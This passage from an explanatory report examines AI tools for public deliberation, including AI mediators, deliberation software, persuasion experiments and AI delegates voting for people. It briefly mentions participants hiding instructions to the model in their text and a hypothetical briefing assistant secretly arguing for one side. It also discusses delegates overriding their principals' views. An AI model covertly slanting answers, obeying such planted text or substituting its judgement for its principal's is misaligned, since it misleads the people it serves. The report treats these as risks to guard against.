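If the model answers both types of question perfectly, the procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. For any statement someone could write and any level of satisfaction, fewer than 20 people would reach that level with the new statement but fall short of it with the one they were given. For example, if 20 people would all be very satisfied with some statement, at least one of them must be very satisfied with the one they were given. If 40 people would be, at least 21 must be. A group of 15 has no such protection on a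 slate of five, but would have it on a slate of seven.

"Balanced" means that the groups are equal in size. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people with one view and one person with the opposite view. A slate with one statement for each side would mention everybody but make the two views look equally common. Their version of the rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the nine people.

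Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and divided a new sample of 100 people into equal groups, each matched to one statement. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The margin of error on the 84 per cent is about 7 points.

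That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't mean anyone came closer to agreeing. A regulator who received five statements about the restart would know more about what people wanted but would still have to choose.

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, suggest that mathematical guarantees may ease concerns about bias in AI-written summaries. The original guarantee assumes that the model never makes a mistake, but Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for models that make mistakes. As the model's errors grow, a neglected group must be larger, and must prefer another statement more strongly, before the guarantee protects it. They also let the organiser set a word limit for the whole slate of statements. Their system did better than four simpler methods on existing drug reviews and data from a Polis conversation,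 but these tests didn't involve a live group.

Group size is a problem here too, because the model has to read material from every participant at once. Fish and colleagues prove that any procedure that avoids this must ask the model an impractically large number of questions to guarantee fair representation in all cases. If people's preferences follow simple enough patterns, the model can work from random samples of participants instead, but an organiser would find it hard to check whether the preferences do.

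| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One statement for about five people, revised once | Experiments in the UK in 2023, including a representative sample of 200 |
| One statement written directly from 1,000 opinions | Proposal |
| 100 tables of ten, merged in stages | Proposal |
| Five statements representing 100 people | US trial on abortion policy |
| A slate with a word limit, allowing for the model's errors | Tests on existing reviews and Polis data |

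### When the predictions are wrong

A simulated election can go wrong if the model mispredicts only a few people's preferences. Suppose two of the four people who prefer the regulator write in a dialect the model handles poorly, so it wrongly predicts that they rank the minister first and the regulator second. The minister now beats the regulator 5 to 4 and the board 7 to 2, and wins outright.

Such errors may mostly affect certain groups. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who express themselves most naturally in non-standard English or another language. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the Habermas Machine's training data. High average accuracy can hide the problem. A model that predicts 90 per cent of choices correctly for 900 people and 60 per cent for another 100 is still 87 per cent accurate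 overall.

Participants vote on the final candidates themselves, which corrects some mistakes, but they can't vote for a statement that the simulated election has already eliminated. The 2026 paper suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them further questions when the model's predictions are uncertain. As with Remesh, an organiser could also check the predictions for each group, here by having a random tenth of the participants rank all 16 candidates.

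Participants may also mislead the model on purpose. Rankings limit how much they can exaggerate their dislike of a statement, because they can only put it last. But they could still pretend to hold a more extreme view to pull the compromise towards them, or hide an instruction to the model in their text. Tessler and colleagues call for more research on such tactics, which people will have more reason to try when the result affects a real decision.

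### Vague statements and invented ones

Nearly everyone on the restart panel would probably support the statement "Training should restart only when it is safe", but it would be useless to the regulator. Designing a system to maximise approval favours statements like this. Tessler and colleagues accept that larger groups could end up with short, bland statements, even though the small groups in their experiments didn't.

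An organiser can test a statement for vagueness by showing it to several outsiders with a few imaginary restart plans and asking which plans the statement would allow. If the outsiders disagree, the statement is too vague. The AI mediator can also write that the group agrees on outside inspections but is divided over whether to wait for the official inquiry. That would be more useful to the regulator than a compromise sentence about safety.

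*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that a system which does so may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. McKinney and Chwalisz also object that the participants never talk to each other. The critique round partly answers both objections because it lets people reject what the machine has written, but they still can't question each other. An AI mediator is therefore better suited to drafting a statement after a discussion than to replacing the discussion.

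A statement can also contain opinions that nobody expressed. Five people would probably notice this, since their opinions total about 325 words, but 1,000 people might not. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites an attempt to summarise public comments for an American government agency with language models, which often made small but significant changes to the meaning. It also cites evidence that models capture common points well but tend to miss rare, important ones. These findings concern older models, and staged drafting would make mistakes easier to catch, but organisers still need to audit the summaries. The AI mediator doesn't check facts either, so if most participants believe something false, the statement may repeat it.

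### The case against models in formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali think that language models should have no role in formal democratic decisions, even if they become more accurate. They argue that democracy's most important function is to let people with conflicting values and interests live together in relative peace. This requires the losers to accept the result. A majority vote gives them a reason to, because the procedure is simple and anyone can check it. If a language model produces the result, the losers can't inspect how it did so, and running it again might give a different answer. They also can't rule out that the model was biased or manipulated.

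They doubt that the experiments tell us much about real politics. Participants in such studies resemble a jury, with little at stake and no parties or lobbyists competing for their support, and almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. They also think a compromise usually fails because of the interests involved, not because nobody has thought of it.

The first argument is strongest when predicted votes settle the outcome. It is weaker against the Habermas Machine, where participants' own votes choose the winner through the Schulze method, a public rule that anyone can apply by hand. But the model still determines what they can vote on, which is a form of agenda control. The argument about real politics is harder to answer, because the UK participants discussed immigration and Brexit knowing that their answers wouldn't change the law. Lazar and Manuali's doubts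 about new proposals matter less for the restart panel, which may have hundreds of proposed conditions and needs help combining them into one text.

Lazar and Manuali do see a role for language models in informal public debate, such as moderating online discussions, translating, and helping people find out what others think. They also think models could eventually help governments summarise public comments, once researchers have worked out what a good summary requires and how to test for it.

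The restart panel could use an AI mediator without giving it the final say. On day 11, the mediator would draft statements from the participants' written opinions. The organisers would run it several times, preferably with models from different companies, to see whether the main conditions stayed the same. None of the models should come from the company that wants to restart its training. Any ten participants could add a statement. On day 12, all 200 participants would rank the statements on a real ballot, and the organisers would publish the anonymous rankings so that anyone could repeat the count.

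## Informing participants and running many small discussions at once

Before the restart panel can judge any draft statement, its 200 members have to learn what happened and discuss it. Splitting them into groups of ten would require 20 good facilitators at three days' notice. Deliberative Polling has a fixed procedure for this stage, and Stanford researchers have built software that can run it without facilitators.

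### The steps of a Deliberative Poll

After the first questionnaire, participants receive a briefing that sets out several proposals, with arguments for and against each. Each small group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a plenary session. Participants then privately fill in the same questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on the proposals, so the result is a set of percentages from before and after the discussion, whereas a citizens' assembly would produce written recommendations.

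A control group of similar people answers both questionnaires but takes no part in between. Organisers can then subtract any change that would have happened anyway:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for outside inspections rises from 50 to 62 per cent on the restart panel. If another AI company admits to a break-in that week, support might also rise from 50 to 57 per cent in the control group. The process would then account for only five points of the panel's 12-point rise. This comparison can't show whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion changed people's minds, because participants get all three. Organisers could measure the briefing's effect separately by giving a third group the briefing alone.

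Participants' opinions can change a lot. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In the newspaper column *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Bzdek (2026) reports that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Fishkin attributes the Republican shift partly to learning that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If he is right, the people who chose which facts to present had a lot of influence over the result.

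### Replacing the moderator with software

With one moderator for every ten people, a discussion among a thousand people needs 100 moderators, and one among a million needs 100,000. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab told Stanford HAI that training thousands of moderators for online events would be too hard, so her lab and a Stanford computing team built a video platform that does a moderator's routine work.

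Participants who want to speak join a queue. The software keeps time, prompts people who have said little and moves the group through its agenda. According to Sharing4Good's *Online Deliberation Platform*, a group that thinks it has covered all the arguments can vote to move on. If the software detects abuse or somebody reports it, the rest of the group must confirm the abuse before the software acts. Near the end, participants write, edit and vote on their questions for the experts.

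In an hour, ten people can speak for six minutes each. Software can make sure everyone gets their six minutes, but it may not detect that a whole group has misunderstood a proposal. A good human moderator would notice, though a bad one might explain the proposal in a slanted way.

The platform's designers compared a Japanese Deliberative Poll that used it with an earlier in-person one on a very similar topic, which had human moderators. They found the online version performed about as well. But they were evaluating their own system, and the two events differed in more than how they were moderated.

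### Meta's forums on AI

Meta, which makes AI models and AI glasses, has worked with Stanford on several Deliberative Polls that it calls Community Forums. The 2023 forum, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's web page *Science and Technology*. The 2024 forum covered India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. One of its two questions was how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

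In November 2025, 319 Americans used the automated platform to discuss AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The figures in the table come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), except those in the third column, which were calculated for this report and exclude people who gave no opinion.

| Proposal | Support before and after | Support among those with an opinion | Change in average rating (0–10) |
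|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should capture only what I direct them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 87.2% | +0.6 |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 67.2% → 81.8% | +1.3 |
| There should be no rules on use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 39.0% → 24.4% | −1.0 |
| People should decide for themselves in public | 59.2% → 67.9% | 66.3% → 69.1% | +0.3 (could be chance) |
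| Governments should decide on use in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Many people who started with no opinion had one by the end, which can make a proposal seem to have won people over. Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by 8.7 points, but by only 2.8 points among those who gave an opinion. Opposition to it barely changed. Support for rules at work and school rose by 17.7 points, and by 14.6 points among those who gave an opinion, so the don't-knows explain little of that shift. An organiser should publish the share of don't-knows next to every percentage.

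The answers also give a regulator unclear guidance, because two-thirds of participants wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, based on social norms, and almost as many opposed having no rules for public use. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them. A final ballot ranking the proposals would have required them to choose.

The lab recruited a control group, which filled in both questionnaires. Before the event, its average ratings differed clearly from the participants' on two of at least 27 proposals, about as many as chance would produce. But the report compares the groups only at the start. Without the control group's later answers, readers can't tell how much of any change in the participants' ratings came from a month's news about AI, or from answering the same questions twice.

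The missing comparison matters because participants in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025 ended more positive about AI's effect on their own lives. The rise ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. For Americans it was 4.6 points in 2023 (from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent) and 9.0 in 2025 (from 38.2 to 47.2). The report puts the fall between the two final American figures at 9.7 points, but the difference between 54.4 and 47.2 is 7.2.

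Meta would benefit from people liking AI more, so a sceptic could suspect that the briefing was slanted. A supporter could reply that people fear unfamiliar technology less once they understand it. A control group couldn't settle this, because it would receive no briefing at all. Organisers could instead ask the company's critics to write a second briefing and send each version to a random half of the participants.

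In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) joined another forum, on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages for these findings, so a company deciding whether to require approval for every payment cannot tell from them whether 55 per cent of participants held a view or 95 per cent.

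Stanford also tests its own method in most of these cases. Fishkin, who invented Deliberative Polling, and Ashish Goel, who leads the computing team behind the platform, both contributed to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Their expertise is an advantage, but another university should have the data and repeat the analysis.

In October 2025 the lab also asked people about Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, and compared the results with control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The margin of error is about 7 points for the 202 participants from across the country. It is about 14 points for Colorado, where the law applies, because only 52 participants came from there.

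### Linking the rooms while people talk

On Stanford's platform, the groups hear from each other only through the questions they send to the experts, so people in one group may never hear an excellent objection raised in another.

Conversational swarm intelligence, a method from the American company Unanimous AI, connects the rooms during the discussion. The software divides a large group into rooms of about five people and puts an AI agent in each. The agent follows the conversation, picks out a point and passes it to the agent in another room, which raises it there as a participant would. The people in that room can accept the point, dispute it or add to it, and their agent passes the result on. The name comes from animals such as schooling fish, which react only to their neighbours but still spread information through the whole school.

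Ideas can travel quickly this way. Suppose the restart panel sits in 40 rooms of five people, and someone in one room raises an objection. Every three minutes, the agents pass it from each room that has heard it to one new room. Two rooms have heard it after three minutes, four after six and all 40 after 18. In practice the agents would have many points to carry, so most points would spread more slowly or disappear.

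Choosing which points to carry is a form of agenda control, and the agents do it hundreds of times an hour without anyone watching. Repetition can also mislead participants, because one person's claim may sound like the view of three separate groups if it reaches a room from three directions. An organiser should make the agents state how many people originally raised each point, and should publish a log of everything the agents passed on or dropped.

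Linking the groups also makes the result harder to interpret. If 20 separate groups all move towards supporting inspections, that is fairly good evidence that the arguments persuaded different kinds of people. It is weaker evidence if the groups have been passing arguments to each other, because one forceful speaker or one badly worded summary could have moved them all.

Unanimous AI has run most of the published tests itself, often on tasks with a correct answer, such as IQ questions or estimates of a quantity. A linked group that does well on these has pooled its knowledge effectively. This is useful evidence that the method would help a group answer a technical question, such as how the AI models escaped, but much weaker evidence that it would help them decide how much risk outsiders should bear. An independent team could test the method by giving everyone the same briefing and linking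 a randomly chosen half of the rooms. It could then ask participants to list the best arguments on each side, and count how many began in another room.

### Who writes the briefing

Participants in a short process rely heavily on the reading the organisers give them. In Meta's forum on glasses, an advisory committee vetted the briefing and also supplied many of the experts for the plenary sessions. This is convenient because both jobs require the same knowledge, but members who overlooked a problem in the briefing would probably overlook it again when answering questions. The forum on AI agents used outside reviewers, including academics in India and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. Some of these reviewers also served as experts.

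For the restart decision, the company, the firms that were attacked and independent researchers could each write two pages, then mark every claim they dispute in the others' pages. The briefing would print the disputed claims side by side. Each party should also list what the others have left out, because a text can mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate. The general chapters, on how training works and the downsides of a pause, don't depend on the accident, so reviewers could check them months in advance.

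Even a fair briefing may not teach people much about how the technology works. In the forum on glasses, the share of participants who could pick the correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38 to 55 per cent. But the share who could say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent, even though sharing data with AI companies was one of the topics. The restart panel's organisers could give a similar test after the first weekend, leaving time to explain things again before the vote.

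### What an AI assistant can add

Participants in the glasses forum could also ask a chatbot questions before the event. It drew only on the briefing materials and refused questions about anything else, and 56.5 per cent of participants used it. An assistant like this can answer at any hour, explain a term repeatedly without embarrassing anyone and work in many languages, but its answers have the same gaps as the briefing. An assistant that searched the web could fill some of these gaps, but with material no reviewer had seen.

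The report doesn't compare what chatbot users and non-users learned. Such a comparison would be misleading, because people keen enough to use a chatbot probably also read the briefing more carefully. Organisers could find out whether the chatbot helps by offering it to a random half of participants first.

They should also measure whether it changes people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

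| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

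Accuracy mattered much less. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Participants in a deliberation therefore can't be relied on to catch an assistant's mistakes on their own.

These models had instructions to persuade, which a briefing assistant shouldn't have. But participants can't see an assistant's instructions, and a slant could change a panel's decision. Suppose the restart panel begins 110 to 90 against outside inspections, and 62 of the opponents use an assistant that secretly argues for inspections. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, 30 of the 62 would switch and inspections would pass by 120 to 80. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some people change their answers after any conversation and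 the panel would also hear from the other side.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's influence on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about public opinion in general, but it wouldn't protect a panel that votes a week after using the assistant.

Given the finding about length, organisers can limit the assistant to about 50 words per answer, and make it link each claim to a paragraph of the briefing. Short answers can still persuade, since the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world. Organisers should therefore also publish the assistant's instructions, have opposing experts check a random sample of its answers, and compare how opinions changed among people who did and didn't have access to it. As with the AI mediator, the model shouldn't come from the company that wants to restart its training. Hackenburg and colleagues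 warn that firms that build such models could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Talking or writing

The persuasion experiments and the Habermas Machine used text, while Stanford's participants speak to each other on video. Speech takes much more of people's time. Tessler and colleagues put a full round of written mediation at about 15 minutes per question. A panel of 200 would therefore spend a total of 50 hours on one question, compared with 200 hours for a one-hour video discussion. For a million people, the difference would be 750,000 hours. Everyone in a video group must also be free at the same time, which is hard for people who work shifts or look after children.

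In return, participants can ask each other what they mean, and ask again if the answer is vague, which they can't do on Polis or through an AI mediator. Six minutes of speech at an ordinary pace is about 900 words, while the average written opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments was 65 words. People may also come to trust each other more. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that organisers of the British Waves trial thought participants seeing each other on video was key to building trust.

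Speech may not change opinions much more than text does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. But persuasion is a poor measure of a conversation's value. A questionnaire about inspections wouldn't show that a participant who still opposes them after an hour can now explain why a neighbour wants them.

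Comparing Stanford's forums with the Habermas Machine experiments can't show whether talking or writing better helps people understand the other side, because the two used different questions and only Stanford's participants received briefings and heard experts. A fair test would give everyone the same briefing, assign them at random to talk or write for the same length of time, and then ask them to describe the other side's case. People on the other side would judge how well they did.

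Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion piece by someone involved in the state's Engaged California programme, describes a survey on AI's economic effects that was open to every California resident in May. Video discussions among a smaller, randomly selected group were to follow in June. The restart panel could divide its work in a similar way, collecting facts and proposed conditions in writing and using its meetings to debate whether to wait for the official inquiry.

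## Letting AI agents take part on people's behalf

Even with an AI mediator, a participant spends about 15 minutes on each question, so someone who wanted a say on 100 questions a year would spend 25 hours. Most people wouldn't do that, but they could send an AI delegate to take part for them. The person it represents, its principal, can read and correct what it writes in their name.

Nobody can correct a simulated population in this way. A researcher gives a language model descriptions of many people, real or invented, and asks how each would answer. A digital twin is a simulated person built from data about a real one, who usually doesn't see the answers. But delegates and twins both depend on predicting what a particular person would say, so tests of twins also provide evidence about delegates.

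### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where anyone can create a delegate. *Habermolt*, its designers' paper of May 2026, describes the process.

1. The agent interviews its principal and saves what seems important in a text file, its memory, which it uses in every later deliberation.
2. On a schedule the principal sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its memory as sufficient. The principal can also send it to a particular deliberation, which starts an interview on that topic.
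3. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions are to state a position first, never to hedge, and to admit it when the memory gives no clear signal.
4. It reads all the other opinions and may propose a shared statement if an important position seems to be missing.
5. It ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from all the agents' rankings.
6. When someone's agent adds a statement, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The agents can move it up or down the next time they run, so there are no rounds.
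7. Each week, the principal gets an email about one thing the agent did, which a language model has picked as the likeliest to misrepresent them. They can edit the text, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it.

### What happened when people used it

By the time of the paper, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Software scored how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions written from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

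Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more unusual views. But 107 opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Opinions from agents with more in memory weren't more distinct either, and were if anything slightly more similar to the rest. An agent may therefore have to ask the person it represents about each topic, which takes some of the time it was meant to save.

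The researchers also compared ten ways of producing the shared statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement represented a participant better than a basic AI-written one did. They also rated how easily an official could act on each statement, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Better than the basic statement (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Ease of acting on it (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
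|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, as on Habermolt | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes the statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The paper concludes that designers must trade specificity against representativeness, because a statement that names a deadline loses the support of people who dislike that deadline. This is plausible, but the two AI judges' scores differ so much that they support it only weakly, and no person judged any of the statements. More specific statements were only slightly less representative in the Anthropic model's scores. For the restart decision, organisers could have a model add deadlines and named bodies to the winning statement, then ask real participants whether they still supported it.

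People rarely corrected what their agents wrote. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Those who did ask for changes often wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" instead of "essential" infrastructure, and one couldn't understand what the agent had written for them. A correction can update the agent's memory, and so its later opinions, but it doesn't fix similar mistakes in earlier deliberations.

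### When a delegate is faithful

A delegate doesn't have to copy its principal's words to represent them well. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging it by the group's result. For each participant, the delegate's error is

| average agreement with the result if the principal takes part − average agreement with the result if the delegate does |

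The averages cover many runs because a language model can write a different statement each time. The strictest version takes the largest error across all the procedures the delegate might be used in. With a perfect delegate, people would like the group's result exactly as much as the one they would have reached if the delegate's principal had taken part in person.

The researchers tried this on records from the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained language models on the critiques of 1,828 people and tested them on another 462. The models read a person's opinion and the draft group statement, then wrote the critique that person might have written. The mediator revised the draft once with the real critiques and once with the generated ones. Compared with the real critiques, those from untrained models led to clearly worse results, while those from trained models made little or no difference.

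This covered only half of a delegate's job, since people had written their own opinions. A model also estimated how much participants would agree with each result, instead of the participants rating it themselves. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They say they built the delegates for simulations and don't advocate using them in place of accountable people.

The test is also weak in large groups, because a delegate can pass it by having little influence. If the restart panel backs outside inspections by 120 to 80, any one delegate could vote at random without changing the outcome. The test is demanding only when delegates replace everyone at once, because any errors they share then add up.

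Suppose 90 of the 200 panel members support inspections and 110 oppose them. Their delegates vote correctly for 90 per cent of the supporters but only 70 per cent of the opponents, because the underlying model is biased towards inspections. Inspections pass by 114 to 86, although 79 per cent of the delegates voted correctly. If the delegates had been 79 per cent accurate on both sides, inspections would have failed, with about 94 votes.

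### How well models predict one person

The best-known results look strong. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with people and had the agents answer a survey of social attitudes. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by how well the person it represented repeated their own answers two weeks later. The agents scored 0.83. At that score, an agent for someone who repeats 80 per cent of their answers gets about 66 per cent right. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews added a modest amount. In economic games, which test what people do with money, the interview-based agents scored 0.66.

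Other researchers found no clear gain in accuracy from knowing more about a person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from detailed personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, and twins built from demographics alone scored 0.746. Near misses earned some credit, so random guesses scored 0.629. The detailed twins were modestly better at predicting who would give higher or lower answers than others, but their answers varied less than people's.

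*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that always guesses the middle will usually be close, but it will be wrong about everyone unusual. In a deliberation, the absence of people with unusual views also matters most.

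Predictions of policy choices are more relevant here. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested six language models, all now old, on data from Brazil's 2022 election, when volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. The models predicted a person's choices better than a rule that assumes everyone always prefers proposals from the candidate on their political side. This shows that a model can pick up views that cross party lines, but the rule is easy to beat.

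Selecting relevant information about a person seems to help a model more than adding more information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a small model got 57.3 per cent of answers exactly right when given a person's whole survey history, and 62.3 per cent when given only a selection of relevant answers. This fits Habermolt's finding about long memories.

A delegate can also hand back questions it is unsure about. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered only when its confidence was above 75 per cent, which left people to answer 48.9 per cent of the questions themselves. On a seven-point scale, the twin's average error was 0.97 on the questions it answered, and the paper's figures imply that it would have been about 1.48 on the rest.

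### Consent to positions nobody has read

People can't meaningfully agree to positions their AI agents take for them if they have never seen those positions. Voters don't have to read everything their elected representatives say, because journalists and opponents watch politicians and voters can remove them, but nobody watches a million private AI agents.

Organisers also cannot rely on asking people whether they feel well represented. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to speak for them on home energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but on new questions the agents matched some people closely and others hardly at all. The agents never chose "neither", although participants sometimes did. Some agents took the opposite side from the person they represented on whether to slow electric car charging when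 renewable generation is low, and all of these agents favoured slowing it.

Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and people's views on unfamiliar subjects can change from one week to the next. But the study shows why principals might miss a shared bias. Each participant saw only their own agent, and some changed their mind to match it. An organiser could detect the bias by asking a random tenth of the principals the same question directly. With 2,000 delegates, that would be 200 people, giving a margin of error of about 7 points.

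Agents may also agree too easily. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented Americans wrote rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget instead to produce lasting disagreement. A regulator who saw only the first set of results might conclude that the public was united.

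### What people miss by staying away

Someone who sends a delegate to a discussion doesn't hear the arguments. Anthis and colleagues tested how much this matters with 746 Americans. Each helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to a discussion in their place, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. People's own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when their agent did.

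The comparison favors delegates because nobody in the study talked to another person, so the small difference is only limited evidence that people lose little by staying away. The study also had no group that answered the budget question twice, so some of the 13.9 points may be ordinary inconsistency between answers.

On a ten-point scale, participants gave the direct discussion 7.6, the delegates 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The paper's headline figure, which comes from one questionnaire, is that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. On the paper's other two measures of satisfaction, they closed about 58 and 40 per cent. They closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

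A designer must also decide what a delegate should do with a good argument that its principal hasn't heard. Suppose the principal favours inspections, and the delegate learns that they would take nine months. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on an old distinction in political theory between representatives who act as their constituents would and trustees who follow their own judgement. An agent of the first kind would ignore the new fact. A trustee might switch sides, but then a company's model would have changed a citizen's vote. It would be better for the agent to stop and ask the principal.

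### Unequal agents

Delegates can differ in how well they argue. In nearly 6,000 further simulations, Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its principal wanted:

closeness = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If a principal wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the closeness is 80. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures, or if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

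People may not notice that they have a weak agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, the stronger of two models got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so instructions may matter less in trading than in a group discussion. A weak agent would be harder to notice in a discussion about AI licences, because people would have no prices to compare.

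An organiser can set a word limit, randomise the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Sharing a model gives all the delegates the same biases, but mixing models gives some people better advocates than others. As with the AI mediator, the organiser could repeat the process with a different model for all the delegates each time and see whether the result changes.

### Uses that hold up

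These objections are strongest when AI delegates' positions count as votes without review, and much weaker when an agent only advises. In a bargaining experiment with 243 people, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that participants strongly preferred an AI adviser, although groups gained most when agents acted alone. Those gains are a weaker argument for letting agents act alone in a deliberation, where there are no winnings to add up.

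A delegate could also draft an answer for the person it represents to approve. *Choose Your Agent* suggests a veto window, in which the agent's decision stands unless the person objects in time. Experience with Habermolt suggests that nearly everyone would stay silent, so organisers should count only answers that people have actively approved. If approval took two minutes per question, 100 questions would take 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of 25 hours.

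Company votes are a promising place to try giving AI agents more independence, since many small shareholders never vote and a mistaken vote would usually do less harm than one on a law. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that the agent report each vote with its reasons and let the shareholder correct it.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that delegates could discuss material that governments or companies can't share, such as the security flaw behind an AI accident. But the people represented couldn't check what had persuaded their delegates, and would lose much of their power to correct them. Officials might use such a discussion to find questions they had missed, but shouldn't treat it as public consent.

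Before a crisis, the restart panel's organisers could rehearse by trying the draft question on several hundred simulated participants, to find confusing wording and test the software. They shouldn't report the answers as public opinion. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding a model's predictions to a random sample estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that accuracy scores don't show how many real answers an organiser can safely do without.

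On days 6 and 7 of the fourteen-day plan, each panel member might vote on only 60 of 400 proposed conditions. An AI delegate could read the other 340 and pick out five the member would probably care about. The member would vote on those personally, and the organisers would count these votes separately, because people who care about a condition aren't a random sample of the panel.

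## Testing a process with real participants

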